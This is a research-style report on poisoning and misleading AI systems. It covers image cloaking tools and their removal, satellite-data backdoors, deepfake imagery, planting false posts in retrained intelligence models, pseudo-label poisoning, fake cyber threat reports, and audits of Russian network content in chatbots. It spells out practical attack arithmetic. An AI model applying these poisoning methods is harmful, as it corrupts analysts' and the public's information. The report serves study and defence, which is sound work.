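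Suppose, with invented figures, that a face has only two features. Alice's unaltered photographs lie near (0, 0), her altered ones lie near (10, 10), and another person, Bob, lies at (3, 1). A recogniser that has only Alice's altered photographs associates her with the area around (10, 10). If a new street-camera picture of her lies at (0.5, 0.2), it is 2.6 units from Bob and 13.6 from that area, so the recogniser identifies her as Bob. If the recogniser also has one unaltered photograph of Alice, at (0, 0), it identifies her correctly because the new picture is only 0.5 units from that photograph.

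### Two tests of the same tool

Shan and colleagues report that Fawkes protected its users completely when it calculated the changes with the same Φ as the recogniser. With a different Φ, the changes moved the features much less. The team restored protection to at least 95% by using models trained to resist small changes, because changes calculated on such models worked more widely. These changes also defeated the commercial services of Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Face++ every time, but those tests used photographs of only one co-author, 50 to set up each service and 32 to test it.

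Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, tested Fawkes on more people and found that it barely worked. They altered the photographs of 100 people in FaceScrub, a collection of pictures of 530 public figures, and then asked the services to identify other pictures of them. They also tested their own tool, LowKey. The table shows how often each service recognised the person:

| Photographs in the database | Amazon, best match | Amazon, among 50 best matches | Microsoft, best match |
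|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Altered by Fawkes | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| Altered by LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

The middle column matters most for investigators, who often look through a list of candidates instead of trusting a single match. In that column, Fawkes made almost no difference to Amazon's results.

LowKey worked better partly because it calculated each change against four face recognition models at once and allowed for the cropping and resizing that happen before recognition. It also included a blurred copy of the picture in the calculation, so blurring the altered picture later did little to restore recognition. Amazon's service listed the right person among its top 50 matches in 2.4% of searches, and saving the pictures as JPEG files, which discards fine detail, raised that only to 3.8%.

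Large photographs were harder to protect. In a smaller test with full-size pictures of ten people, Amazon's service still found the right person among its 50 best matches 32.5% of the time. Cherepanova and colleagues blame the services' cropping and rescaling, which affect large pictures more. LowKey also left visible spots on people's skin, and a fainter version gave less protection.

Not all of these tests involved data poisoning in the strict sense. Microsoft's service updates its model on the uploaded pictures, but Amazon's apparently doesn't train on its gallery, so the altered photographs didn't change its model.

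### Published pictures are fixed, but models can change

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that no tool for altering photographs can protect people from facial recognition for long. Once a company has copied an altered photograph, the user can no longer change it, but the company can later switch to a better model. The photograph has to fool every future model to keep protecting the user, so the protection fails as soon as the company adopts one that resists the alterations already in its collection.

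A better tool would protect only new photographs. The company could ignore those and keep using the old ones, because faces change slowly enough that pictures of someone at 20 can identify them at 30. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that better alterations cannot keep pace with better recognisers.

They tested this on FaceScrub by altering all of one person's stored photographs, and repeated the experiment with 20 people. An ordinary recogniser misidentified 55% to 77% of new pictures of the protected people, compared with 8% for everyone else. They then tried two ways of defeating the protection.

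Researchers ran the public photo-altering tools on photographs of people other than those the tools protected, and trained the facial recogniser to give the altered and original versions of each face similar features. Its error rate for the protected people then fell to the average for everyone. The researchers also trained a detector that found 99.8% of altered photographs, and 99.8% of the photographs it flagged were altered.

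The other way was to use a newer recogniser, built without any knowledge of the tools. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, fooled only the recogniser it was designed against. An update from April 2021 caused a 100% error rate in the recogniser it targeted but failed against MagFace, which had come out a month earlier. LowKey did fool MagFace. But when the researchers built a recogniser from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, its error rate was only 16% on people protected by LowKey, compared with about 8% on unaltered pictures.

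Updating Fawkes didn't protect people who had already used the first version. The update had completely fooled one recogniser, but that recogniser made errors only 6% of the time when half of a person's photographs had been altered with the old version and half with the new one. A single unaltered photograph could also break the protection, as in the example of Alice and Bob.

The main experiments compared faces with a gallery, but the researchers also trained classifiers directly on the altered photographs, which is poisoning in the strict sense. Training on examples from the public tools defeated the alterations in this setting too. The datasets were tidy and only one person at a time used a tool, which may have made the company's task easier than it would be in practice.

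This argument is convincing for someone who wants lifelong privacy, but weaker for someone who wants to mislead an intelligence service for a few weeks, since the service may not have replaced its recogniser by then. It also relies on faces staying the same, which lets a service ignore new pictures of them. A service can't do that with vehicles, because armies repaint and replace them.

### Nightshade and the number of pictures it takes

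Nightshade, another University of Chicago tool, targets models that generate pictures from text. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) built it to give artists a way to punish developers who scrape their work without permission. If enough altered pictures enter the training data, a model asked for a dog produces a picture of a cat.

The researchers first tried the obvious method of attaching captions about dogs to pictures of cats. When they trained one model from scratch on a million pictures, 500 mislabelled ones were enough for human judges to rate 82% of the results as wrong. With 1,000 mislabelled pictures, the figure rose to 98%.

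Nightshade needs fewer pictures and doesn't mislabel them. It starts with a real photograph of a dog and an accurate caption, uses an image model to generate a picture of a typical cat, and shifts the photograph's features towards the cat's with the same kind of calculation as Fawkes. People still see a dog. The altered photographs all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary dog pictures vary so much that their effects partly cancel out. With about 50 altered pictures, the attack succeeded 70 to 80% of the time, and with 200 it succeeded more than 84% of the time.

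These numbers are small partly because the training sets were small. Most of the models in the study were already pretrained, and the researchers poisoned only an update of 100,000 pictures, so 100 altered pictures would make up 0.1% of it. For the model trained from scratch, the number of altered pictures needed grew in proportion to the number of clean pictures of the subject, and was about 2% of that number. LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million pictures, has about 624,000 related to dragons. If the 2% figure held at that scale, an attacker would need roughly 12,500 altered pictures to poison "dragon".

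For a subject with only 5,000 clean pictures, the same calculation gives 100. So an obscure vehicle is a much easier target than a dog, just as a minor port is an easier target for planted text than a whole war.

General-purpose filters worked poorly against Nightshade. One common filter scores how well each caption describes its picture and discards poor matches. When set to reject 10% of clean pictures, it caught 89% of pictures that were simply mislabelled but only 47% of Nightshade's pictures, and removing those barely reduced the attack's success. Writing new captions automatically didn't help much either, because the captioning model usually still described the altered dog pictures as dogs.

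This result also suggests that Nightshade would be of limited use against an intelligence service. The altered pictures misled the image generators, but the filter and the captioning model mostly interpreted them correctly. Models that sort photographs are often more like the filter than the generators, so an attacker would probably have to calculate new changes aimed at them.

Further training on clean pictures did not quickly fix a poisoned model. Shan and colleagues poisoned a model with 500 pictures, then trained it on 200,000 clean ones. The attack still succeeded 84% of the time.

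### Cleaning the pictures before training

It is more effective to find or clean the altered pictures before training. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, used the fact that anyone can download Nightshade. They generated their own altered pictures and trained a model to recognise the pattern that the tool leaves behind. LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and did not flag any clean ones. It also estimates the change, δ̂, and subtracts it:

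*x*(clean) = *x*(altered) − δ̂

as *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. For an artist, it may be enough if a developer detects a picture and leaves it out. For someone trying to poison a model, detection alone is a failure.

If an alteration tool were secret, developers would lack the examples that LightShed learns from. But in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) used no examples, only ordinary image generators and a request such as "Denoise this image". This removed alterations in all eight of their case studies, which cover watermarks, protection against deepfakes and protection of artists' styles. It also worked better than specialised removal methods, including LightShed, in the four cases where one was available for comparison.

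Pleimling and colleagues found that larger and newer generators removed more of the changes made to images, and they tried and failed to design a change that would survive. Earlier, the second version of Glaze, a tool that hides an artist's style, had made more visible changes than the first, but *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) reports that they were no harder to defeat in a test with one cartoonist's work.

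Running every scraped picture through an image generator is expensive, and strong settings can alter a person's face or other real details. A service that used this method would have to keep the originals for its analysts and train on the cleaned copies. The generator might also smooth away the markings that distinguish one vehicle from another.

### Satellite images and geolocation

Overhead pictures usually come from satellite operators, so posting a fake one online does not put it in an operator's archive. A fake is more likely to reach a model through a labelled dataset that someone else has prepared. *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022) notes that people often use third-party datasets or pretrained models because collecting their own data is costly.

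*AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022), a survey, describes an early experiment in which a team added a trigger pattern to satellite pictures, changed their labels and trained a classifier on them alongside clean pictures. The backdoor worked on a land-use dataset and a road-quality dataset. But the attack relied on control over the labels, which someone who only posts pictures does not have.

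Military object detectors are harder to poison in this way because they have to find an object in a larger scene as well as name it. *AutoDetect* (2025), a study of poisoning these detectors, points out that testers would notice if a model suddenly missed every vehicle of one type. It therefore concentrates on backdoors triggered by a patch in the picture.

Much of the recent work on misleading geolocation models, which estimate where a photograph was taken, alters the photograph the model is asked to locate rather than its training data. *Defending from GeoLocalization through Adversarial Road Trips* (Niccoli, Becattini and Seidenari, 2026) uses small pixel changes to steer a model step by step towards a chosen place. *GeoCloak* (2026) removes, replaces or adds visible clues such as street signs. This favours the attacker, who can adapt each new picture to a model that is already in use.

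*GEO-Detective* (2025) tested the effect of forging location metadata, the coordinates that a camera can store in a photograph's file. The forged coordinates had no effect on an AI agent built on OpenAI's o3, which relied on the visible content of the image. They could do more harm in training, because geolocation systems learn from photographs with known locations. If a developer takes those locations from the metadata, any forged coordinates become false labels in the training data.

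### Fabricated scenes

Image generators can now produce convincing overhead pictures of places that don't exist. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) explains that detectors for fake faces are of little use here because they look for signs such as unnatural blinking and skin texture. The paper's own detectors were trained on about 134,000 real and generated satellite pictures. Typical signs of a fake include repeated textures and abrupt changes in terrain. Newer collections, such as *GDD* (2026) and *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* (2026), are also meant for finding which part of a real picture someone has changed.

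The 2026 war between Israel, the United States and Iran produced many fakes. Wullman (2026), in *לא רק טילים ומטוסים*, an article on the Israeli news site Ynet, describes AI-manipulated satellite pictures and decoy targets as part of campaigns to mislead governments and the public. *Spotting Fake Satellite Imagery* (2026), a post by the map and satellite image publisher Soar Atlas, discusses an AI-generated picture that went viral in March and seemed to show aircraft silhouettes painted on the ground as decoys. The company warns that many fakes show more detail than commercial satellites can capture and lack the name of the satellite operator that supposedly took the picture.

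Combat footage has the same problem. A video of a burning American aircraft carrier circulated in September 2026 as evidence of an Iranian missile strike. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows American Carrier On Fire After Iranian Missile Attack* (2026) found that the video was AI-generated and had been online since at least March.

A fabricated scene may do little harm to a model that only recognises objects. If the generated carrier looks realistic and is labelled "ship on fire", the model learns roughly the right thing. The damage is greater if the image is labelled as a real event, because a model that learns from records of attacks would then count one that never happened. This is an inference from how such models work, since the fact-checks and articles describe effects on people rather than models.

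### Real pictures with false captions

In October 2026, people shared a genuine video of a market fire in the United Arab Emirates as a strike on Israel. The fire was in 2020, according to Full Fact's *Video of 2020 market fire in UAE reshared as strike on Israel* (2026). Four days earlier, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, had examined a compilation of supposed American strikes on Iran and found that it combined fake material with real clips from Lebanon and Gaza. A check only for signs of AI generation would have passed the real clips.

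People can also mislabel a real picture by calling it fake. Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, argue that generative AI lets every side cast doubt on documented events. They begin with the American strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. A fake-image detector trained on labels from such disputes could learn to reject authentic evidence.

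These cases show that false pictures circulated, some of them widely, but not that any entered a training set, which the fact-checkers weren't looking for. To prove that one did, someone would have to find the file or its web address in a dataset, together with the false caption.

The mislabelled cats in the Nightshade study and the swapped pictures in the LAION-400M experiment show that wrong captions can mislead a model if they get into its training data. However, the captions in both experiments contradicted what the pictures showed, and neither study tested false dates or places.

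### What survives, and what anyone can do

The three methods hold up differently when a developer processes the pictures and trains again:

| Method | Resizing and compression | Retraining | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes | Often survive compression; rescaling large pictures weakens them | Newer models may ignore them, and developers can remove them first | Little with a public tool, a lot without one |
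| Fabricated scenes | The scene survives | Return if the picture and its label stay in the data | Little, with an image generator |
| False captions, dates or locations | Unaffected | Return until someone corrects or removes them | None |

The pixel changes made by Fawkes and LowKey withstood ordinary JPEG compression in their makers' tests, though compression undoes some other kinds of altered training image. The main weakness of pixel changes is that a developer can clean the stored pictures or switch to a new model, and the person who posted them can't respond. Public tools make the method easy, but they also give developers examples to train a detector on.

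False captions don't depend on the weaknesses of any particular model, so a better image-recognition model won't necessarily fix them. Poisoning a model with false captions took more pictures than using Nightshade did, and the caption filter caught most of the crude false captions. The filter would probably miss many false dates and places, because it checks only whether the words fit the picture. For example, the caption "Market fire after a strike on Israel" fits a video of a market fire in the Emirates.

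## How could repeated retraining let an outsider steer an intelligence model?

If a service collects new posts and retrains its model every month, an outsider gets a new chance to plant content every month, rather than the single chance they would get if the model were trained once. Retraining also works against the outsider, because old posts drop out of the training data and genuine new ones arrive. Which effect is stronger depends on how much other people write about the subject and whether the model's own output ends up in later training data.

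### Why the share of a topic matters

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service trains a text model on its last four rounds of collection, which together contain 100,000 posts. Of these, 1,000 concern one air base, so each round brings in about 250 genuine posts about it. An outsider who wants the base to look deserted adds 125 posts about it in each of four rounds and then stops.

| Round | Planted posts in the training set | Share of posts about the base | Share of all posts |
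|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 11% | 0.12% |
| 2 | 250 | 20% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 375 | 27% | 0.37% |
| 4 | 500 | 33% | 0.50% |
| 5 | 375 | 27% | 0.37% |
| 6 | 250 | 20% | 0.25% |
| 7 | 125 | 11% | 0.12% |
| 8 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

At the peak, planted posts make up only one in 200 posts in the whole dataset, but one in three posts about the base. To make up a third of the whole dataset, the outsider would have needed 50,000 posts instead of 500.

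If the outsider keeps going, the share stops rising after the fourth round, because each new batch replaces an old one. With *p* planted and *g* genuine posts about the topic in each round, it settles at

*p* / (*p* + *g*) = 125 / (125 + 250) = 33%

This formula doesn't include the size of the dataset or the number of rounds the service keeps. Keeping twelve rounds instead of four would make the planted share build up and fade more slowly, but the limit would be the same. The limit depends as much on the number of genuine posts as on the number of planted ones. If the air force took away its conscripts' phones and genuine posts fell to 50 a round, the same 125 planted posts would eventually make up 71% of the topic.

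The training formula explains why the topic's share counts. Suppose every planted post says that the base is empty, every genuine one says that it is in use, and the model gives "empty" a probability *q*. If *s* is the planted share of the topic, the average loss on posts about the base is

−*s* log *q* − (1 − *s*) log(1 − *q*)

which is smallest when *q* = *s*. Posts about football or floods add nothing to this expression, however many there are. A model that learned about the base only from these posts would therefore end up giving "empty" a probability of 33%. If the service's software displays that probability, analysts see it climb from the first round. If the software displays only the likelier answer, they see no change until the planted posts outnumber the genuine ones.

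Real models are less tidy than this, because the same parameters serve every topic and earlier training also affects the answer.

### How models respond to a mixture of true and false text

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued pretraining language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on texts about 52 facts, such as which animal runs fastest. They wrote a true and a false version of each fact in several styles, including news, forum posts and encyclopedia entries, and varied the share of false texts to measure how the models responded.

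When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50%, they gave it 27–33% of the time, and at 90% or more, over 55% of the time. The share of unclear answers hardly changed, so the models mostly switched from right answers to wrong ones without first giving more unclear ones.

The planted share in the air base example, 33%, lies between the first two settings. But the training text in this experiment contained only the 52 facts, so the false share of the topic was also the false share of the whole dataset. The experiment can't show whether false text that makes up a third of a topic has the same effect when it is only 0.5% of the data. Earlier experiments suggest it might. Nightshade needed more altered pictures when there were more clean pictures of the same subject, and the preference for Citroen seemed to depend more on the amount of planted text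 than on its share of the training data.

Churina and colleagues also found that concrete, widely known facts shifted more than specialised or time-specific ones. Obscure subjects may still be easier targets for an outsider, mainly because few other people write about them. The study did not test this advantage, because the researchers controlled how much true and false text the models trained on.

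Models often kept giving the right answer through a long stretch of training, then switched to a wrong one within a short stretch. If the same happened across rounds of collection, a service could test its model after three rounds, find nothing wrong and get a different answer after the fourth. But the experiment was a single continuous run, without the genuine new material that each round of collection would bring.

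Early in training, a model asked to justify a false answer could give a coherent explanation, such as that helium has four protons. Later, the explanations broke down into repetition. The poisoned models also did much worse on a standard test of common sense. Models trained only on true versions did slightly worse too, so some of the damage came from training on such narrow text. A service that ran general tests after each update might notice a problem, but the tests would not show that it concerned the air base.

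### What happens when the planting stops

In the example, the last planted posts leave the training set in round 8. If the service starts each round from the same clean base model, the posts stop affecting the model at that point. Starting from the previous round's model takes less compute, but that model's parameters still reflect posts that are no longer in the data.

Such an effect can fade quickly or slowly. Souly and colleagues planted their language-switching backdoor using three different ways of mixing the poisoned documents into the training data. All three versions worked almost perfectly at first, but clean training weakened them at different rates, and two of them appear to have switched rank in effectiveness by 3,000 steps. The researchers drew no general rule from three cases. A false belief about an air base might fade faster than the backdoor, because genuine posts contradict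 it.

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports mixed results across the field on whether poisoning withstands defences, survives further training and survives a change of task. It treats these as separate properties and finds that each depends on the attack and on how people use the model. No single number of retraining rounds on clean data would therefore guarantee that a model has recovered.

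### Pseudo-labels

If a service lets a model label new posts, an outsider can exploit this without supplying any labels. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) tested such an attack on image classifiers that train on a few pictures labelled by people and many unlabelled ones. The classifier predicts a label for each unlabelled picture and trains on that label once its confidence score is high enough.

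Suppose the outsider wants the classifier to label one particular picture of a lorry as a bus. The outsider starts with a picture of a bus that people have already labelled and creates a series of blends, each slightly more like the lorry. Each picture in the series is

*x*(α) = (1 − α) · *x*(bus) + α · *x*(lorry)

with α running from 0 to 1. The classifier labels the first one correctly as a bus. The next looks almost the same, so it gets the same label, and the classifier trains on it. That makes "bus" the likeliest label for the one after, and so on until the label reaches the lorry. No picture in the series came with a false label. The classifier produced the false ones itself.

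Carlini tested this on three public datasets. When planted pictures made up 0.1% of the unlabelled data, 67% of attacks succeeded, and at 0.5%, 91% did. In the most widely used of the three datasets, which has 50,000 pictures, 0.1% is about 50. A comparable attack on pictures with correct human labels had needed 1%. The poisoned classifiers were as accurate as clean ones on other pictures, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

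The attack succeeded over 80% of the time on the three most accurate training methods but rarely on four older ones, probably because the newer methods learn more from the unlabelled pictures. Adding human labels often made the attack less successful. With one method, raising the number of labelled pictures from 40 to 4,000 cut successful attacks from five out of eight to one, but with another, seven out of eight succeeded at both label counts.

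One of Carlini's tests resembles a service's retraining. Carlini trained a classifier on half of the unlabelled pictures, put the planted ones in the other half and resumed training from the existing model. Eight out of ten attacks succeeded, and they took effect quickly. The attacker had a copy of the existing model and used it to find a starting picture close to the target. An outsider could get a copy of a public base model, but not of a service's private one. An attacker who planted 1% of the data without knowing any of the labelled pictures got the chosen label only about half the time, although the target picture was always mislabelled.

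The spreading labels also make the attack detectable. Carlini recorded the label the classifier guessed for each picture after each pass through the data, then looked for pictures whose labels changed just after those of a few others. This found every planted picture in his tests, but it required training the classifier twice. He expected future attacks to get around it.

These experiments planted new pictures during training. In a service, pseudo-labels could also prolong an old effect after the outsider has stopped. Suppose all the planted posts are gone, but the current model still mislabels 30% of genuine posts about the air base. The service uses it to label the next training set, and staff correct a tenth of the mistakes. If each new model reproduces the remaining mistakes, the error rate falls to 27%, then to about 24%, and takes about seven rounds to halve. A model might instead learn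 whichever label is more common for such posts. Mistakes in 30% of the labels would then disappear in one round, but mistakes in 60% would spread to all of them.

### When the model decides what to collect

Collection software can't follow every account, so a service may use its model's output to decide where to look next. For example, it could follow more accounts from places where the model finds a lot of military activity and drop accounts whose posts the model marks as irrelevant. This report relies on reasoning, not experimental results, to describe how this would change a planted effect.

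Suppose the outsider's posts lead the model to mark real reports from the air base as irrelevant. The software then drops the local accounts that wrote them, and the number of genuine posts it collects about the base falls from 250 a round to 50. The next model is trained on less evidence that the base is in use, so it ranks the area even lower. The outsider can then stop posting, because the software no longer collects the posts that would have corrected the model.

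Invented activity is harder to sustain this way. If the model wrongly reports aircraft at a disused airfield, the software searches that area more closely and may find posts from residents showing that the runway is unused. The false report lasts only if the closer search adds more of the outsider's accounts than genuine ones. That could happen where almost nobody else posts, or if the software finds new accounts by following links from those it already treats as reliable.

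### Copied reports that look like confirmation

An outsider can get 125 false posts into the training set by writing only 25, if people who believe them copy each one four times. The copies do more harm if software treats them as independent sources.

Suppose analysts think there is a 10% chance that the aircraft have left the base, and that a report of their departure is three times as likely if they really have left. One report raises the probability to 25%. Each further independent report multiplies the odds by three again, so four of them give

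(1/9) × 3⁴ = 9

or odds of nine to one, which is a probability of 90%. If the last three reports only copied the first, the right answer is still 25%.

Automated event databases contain this kind of mistake even when no one is attacking them. *Research on the Development and Application of the GDELT Event Database* (2025) examined GDELT events in the United States on 48 days of 2021 and found that up to 20% were duplicates. The study counted two records as duplicates if they had the same participants, type and place and were within 24 hours of each other. This rule would wrongly merge two real protests in the same city on the same day, and it would miss a copy that GDELT had coded differently.

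GDELT can also record several events from one sentence. *The Drivers of Global News Spreading Patterns* (2023) gives an example, based on GDELT's documentation, in which the United States criticises Russia for sending troops to Crimea, where a clash had injured ten civilians. GDELT would record the criticism, the deployment and the clash as three events. One false sentence could likewise produce several false events, even before anyone copied it.

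The records are often wrong even when the source articles are right. Three reviewers for the 2025 GDELT study compared 1,200 records with their source articles and found the participants and event type correct in only about 55%, even though they counted incomplete entries as correct. A 2016 comparison in *Science* looked at protests in Latin America. Singer reports in *Study*, a Northeastern University article about that research, that only 21% of the protests in GDELT were real. Software could mistake a candidate "protesting" a rival's remarks for a demonstration. ICEWS, a crisis early-warning system then maintained by the defence company Lockheed Martin, was more accurate but counted some protests more than once.

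These studies measured ordinary mistakes and copying, not deliberate manipulation, but they suggest that a few hundred invented events would be hard to spot among so many accidental errors. The errors may also make it harder to steer a forecast through the data, since a model trained on noisy counts may give them little weight.

People who build forecasts from event data try to remove duplicates. *Forecasting Change in Conflict Fatalities with Dynamic Elastic Net* (2022) counted each GDELT event once and kept only events that appeared in an article's opening paragraph. However, its formulas also use GDELT's count of media mentions for each event, so widespread copying could still affect the forecast. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014), which used ICEWS, warns that growing news coverage produces more false and duplicate events even if the world stays the same. Adjusting for a country's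 total number of events helps with that general growth but would do less against a burst of false stories about a single border crossing.

A statistical model can also estimate which events are genuine. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) describes one that Fritz and colleagues applied to the Syrian civil war. The model treats the data as a mixture of real events, which follow patterns such as rivalry and retaliation, and noise, which doesn't. A random coding error stands out against these patterns, but an invented clash between two groups that often fight would probably look genuine.

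Checking old records by hand is difficult too. Klimin (2026), in *Agreement Between Reconstructed and Native GDELT GKG Records*, tried to retrieve 577,221 English-language articles that GDELT had processed between 2020 and 2025. After duplicates and unusable pages were removed, about a third of the articles remained, and only 27% of those from 2020. GDELT's own software isn't public, so Klimin wrote a substitute from the documentation. Its agreement with GDELT's results was 0.65 for the people named in an article and 0.42 for organisations, where 1 is perfect agreement. An investigator checking a suspicious burst of reports from several years ago might therefore be unable to read many of the articles or repeat the coding.

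### Summaries that return as data

A model's summaries could keep a planted claim in the training data after the original post has dropped out. This too is an inference from how such systems work. Suppose a planted post enters the air base collection in round 4, and a language model summarises it in a weekly report in round 6. If the service later adds its reports to the training data, the summary is dated round 6, so it stays two rounds longer than the post. A summary of that summary would stay even longer.

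Summarising can also remove the reasons for doubt. A post that began "a local channel claims" may become a plain statement that the aircraft have left, with no link to the channel. If the service later discovers that the channel was fake and deletes its posts, the summary remains because nothing links it to them. An analyst may also mistake the post and its summary for two sources that agree.

Published accounts of the CIA's summarising tool don't say whether its summaries become training data. A service could keep such summaries out of training by marking everything its models write. That is harder with text from the web, where people publish model-written summaries without saying so.

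### Fake threat reports in a knowledge graph

Cyber threat intelligence is information about hackers, malware and software flaws, much of it from reports on blogs, on social media and by security companies. Cyber-defence software often extracts facts from these reports automatically and stores them in a knowledge graph. Because the reports are public and the software is well documented, researchers can test more of this process than they can for military intelligence.

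The 2023 survey *NLP-Based Techniques for Cyber Threat Intelligence* describes an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's GPT-2 to write fake threat reports. They fine-tuned the smallest version of the model on 1,000 security news articles, 16,000 records of software flaws and 500 technical reports about hacking groups. Given the first sentence of a real report, the model wrote a new continuation. One fake described APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored group, as based in Moscow.

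The researchers then asked ten security professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, to judge short texts as true or fake. Each person saw 56 texts, half of them fake, and wasn't allowed to look anything up. They accepted 220 of the 280 fakes (79%) and 206 of the 280 genuine texts (74%), so they could not tell fake from genuine. At work, they could have searched for other reports about APT41, which would have exposed that fake quickly. But the fakes they caught tended to contain language errors, and current models make far fewer than GPT-2 did.

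To test the software, the team fed a fake report about the SolarWinds hack into a working extraction system. The system added a false link to the graph, indicating that the hackers had used a technique involving a click on an icon. A query for campaigns that used this technique then returned SolarWinds. The researchers called this data poisoning, but they didn't train a model on the graph and only discussed what might happen to one that learned from it. They also put the report into the system themselves, so the test doesn't show how often a fake report posted on the web would reach such a system.

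Researchers had already proposed checking reports before they enter such a system. *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* (2018) suggests a reputation score for each source, such as the author of a Reddit post. After the GPT-2 experiment, some of the same researchers worked on tracing where each fact came from. In *Combating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence using Provenance in Cybersecurity Knowledge Graphs*, Mitra, Piplai and colleagues added each report's publisher, author, date and web address to the knowledge graph, along with links to the reports it drew on.

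These links could help an analyst recognize copied reports. If four articles all derive from one blog post, the analyst can count them as one source, as long as the articles name the post. Once somebody has exposed a source as fake, the analyst can also use the graph to find every fact that came from it.

The scoring is weaker. Mitra and colleagues gave detailed reports written after an incident a fixed value of 0.7 and blogs 0.3, so a fake that imitates an incident report would get the higher value. The rest of the score depends partly on how often a publisher or author appears in the graph, so someone might be able to raise it by publishing a lot. The team demonstrated the system on two genuine reports and didn't test it on fakes.

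Newer work checks the claims themselves. In *KGV*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) combined a language model with a knowledge graph to judge whether a threat report is credible. Their system scored 5.7% higher than earlier methods on a test set they built for the purpose. Such a check depends on the quality of the facts in the graph. If a service built the graph from open reports too, an early fake could help later ones pass.

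### Four things an outsider might want

An outsider might want to hide an activity, invent one, shift an assessment or make the model useless. The experiments support these aims to different degrees:

| Aim | Closest experimental support | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Hide an activity | Pseudo-label poisoning made classifiers mislabel a chosen picture | That this would work for many different pictures or posts, and that collection would then move elsewhere |
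| Invent an activity | A fake report put a false link into a knowledge graph | That a model trained on such records would predict or report false events |
| Shift an assessment | Continued training on false text changed models' answers | That the effect would build up over separate rounds, at a small share of all the data |
| Make the model useless | Altered training data made a spam filter no better than chance | That a service would fail to notice, or could not go back to an older model |

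The claim that an outsider could shift an assessment has the most direct support, because the experiments changed the training text and then measured the answers. The air base example adds only the assumption that a service trains on a moving window of posts about a subject few people discuss. The weakest part of the scenario is access, because the outsider has to get posts into the collection round after round without the service noticing that the posts come from related accounts.

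Hiding something is harder than the success rates for pseudo-labels suggest. Each attack hid one picture the attacker had chosen in advance, but a real troop movement appears in many pictures the attacker has never seen. It may be easier to stop people from reporting the movement. David Lazer, one of the researchers behind the 2016 comparison, told Singer that an event missing from the news will be missing from every event database, however important.

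An outsider may not need to change a trained model to fake an activity, because a false record in a graph or an event count can mislead an analyst directly.

In the oldest of these experiments, which Carlini cites, Nelson and colleagues reduced the spam filter to guessing by altering 1% of its training data. In the air base example, 1% would be 1,000 posts, twice as many as in the whole campaign against the base. The damage would be obvious, and staff could return to the previous month's model within a day. The outsider would gain more by making the model slightly unreliable for a long time, so that analysts gradually stopped using it, but none of these experiments tested how analysts respond to a model that is sometimes wrong.

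## Has anyone done this to a real system?

The best-known claim that planted content has changed real AI systems concerns the Pravda network. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on false stories the network had spread. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that the chatbots repeated those stories in 33% of their answers. Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put the figure at 5%. They attributed the repetition to data voids (topics with few reliable sources) and found little evidence of successful manipulation.

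### Two audits of the same network

NewsGuard chose 15 false claims that Pravda sites had published between April 2022 and February 2025. It put each claim to each chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Some of these requests included instructions to bypass the chatbot's safety rules.

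Alyukov and colleagues used 13 prompts. Five came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned broad claims that major news outlets had debunked, and five closely followed details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as one about biological laboratories in Armenia. On 22 April 2025, they entered every prompt into ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 four times from Manchester and four times from Bern.

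| | March 2025 audit | October 2025 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts per chatbot | 45 | 13, each entered 8 times |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers repeating a false claim | 151 (34%) | 21 (5%) |
| Answers linking to Pravda | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

The audits differ much more on how often chatbots repeated false claims than on how often they linked to Pravda. Some of the difference comes from the scoring. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if the chatbot repeated the claim with a warning. A third of its prompts also imitated a propagandist, which few analysts would do when questioning a chatbot.

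The dates may matter too, because Alyukov and colleagues ran their test almost seven weeks after NewsGuard published, which gave developers time to block the sites and journalists time to write about the false claims. NewsGuard had asked why Zelenskyy banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, and six of the ten chatbots explained the ban, although it never happened. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), records no links to Pravda in the answers. The milder wording or the later date could explain that. UTS (2025), the website of the University of Technology Sydney, published an informal retest that November in which ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed the same claim and linked to fact-checkers.

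### How far data voids explain the answers

In the second audit, all 34 links to Pravda appeared in answers to the ten narrow prompts, and none in the 96 answers about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if the network had successfully groomed the models, its links would have appeared across all types of prompt. They say the chatbots cited Pravda on obscure subjects because their searches found little else.

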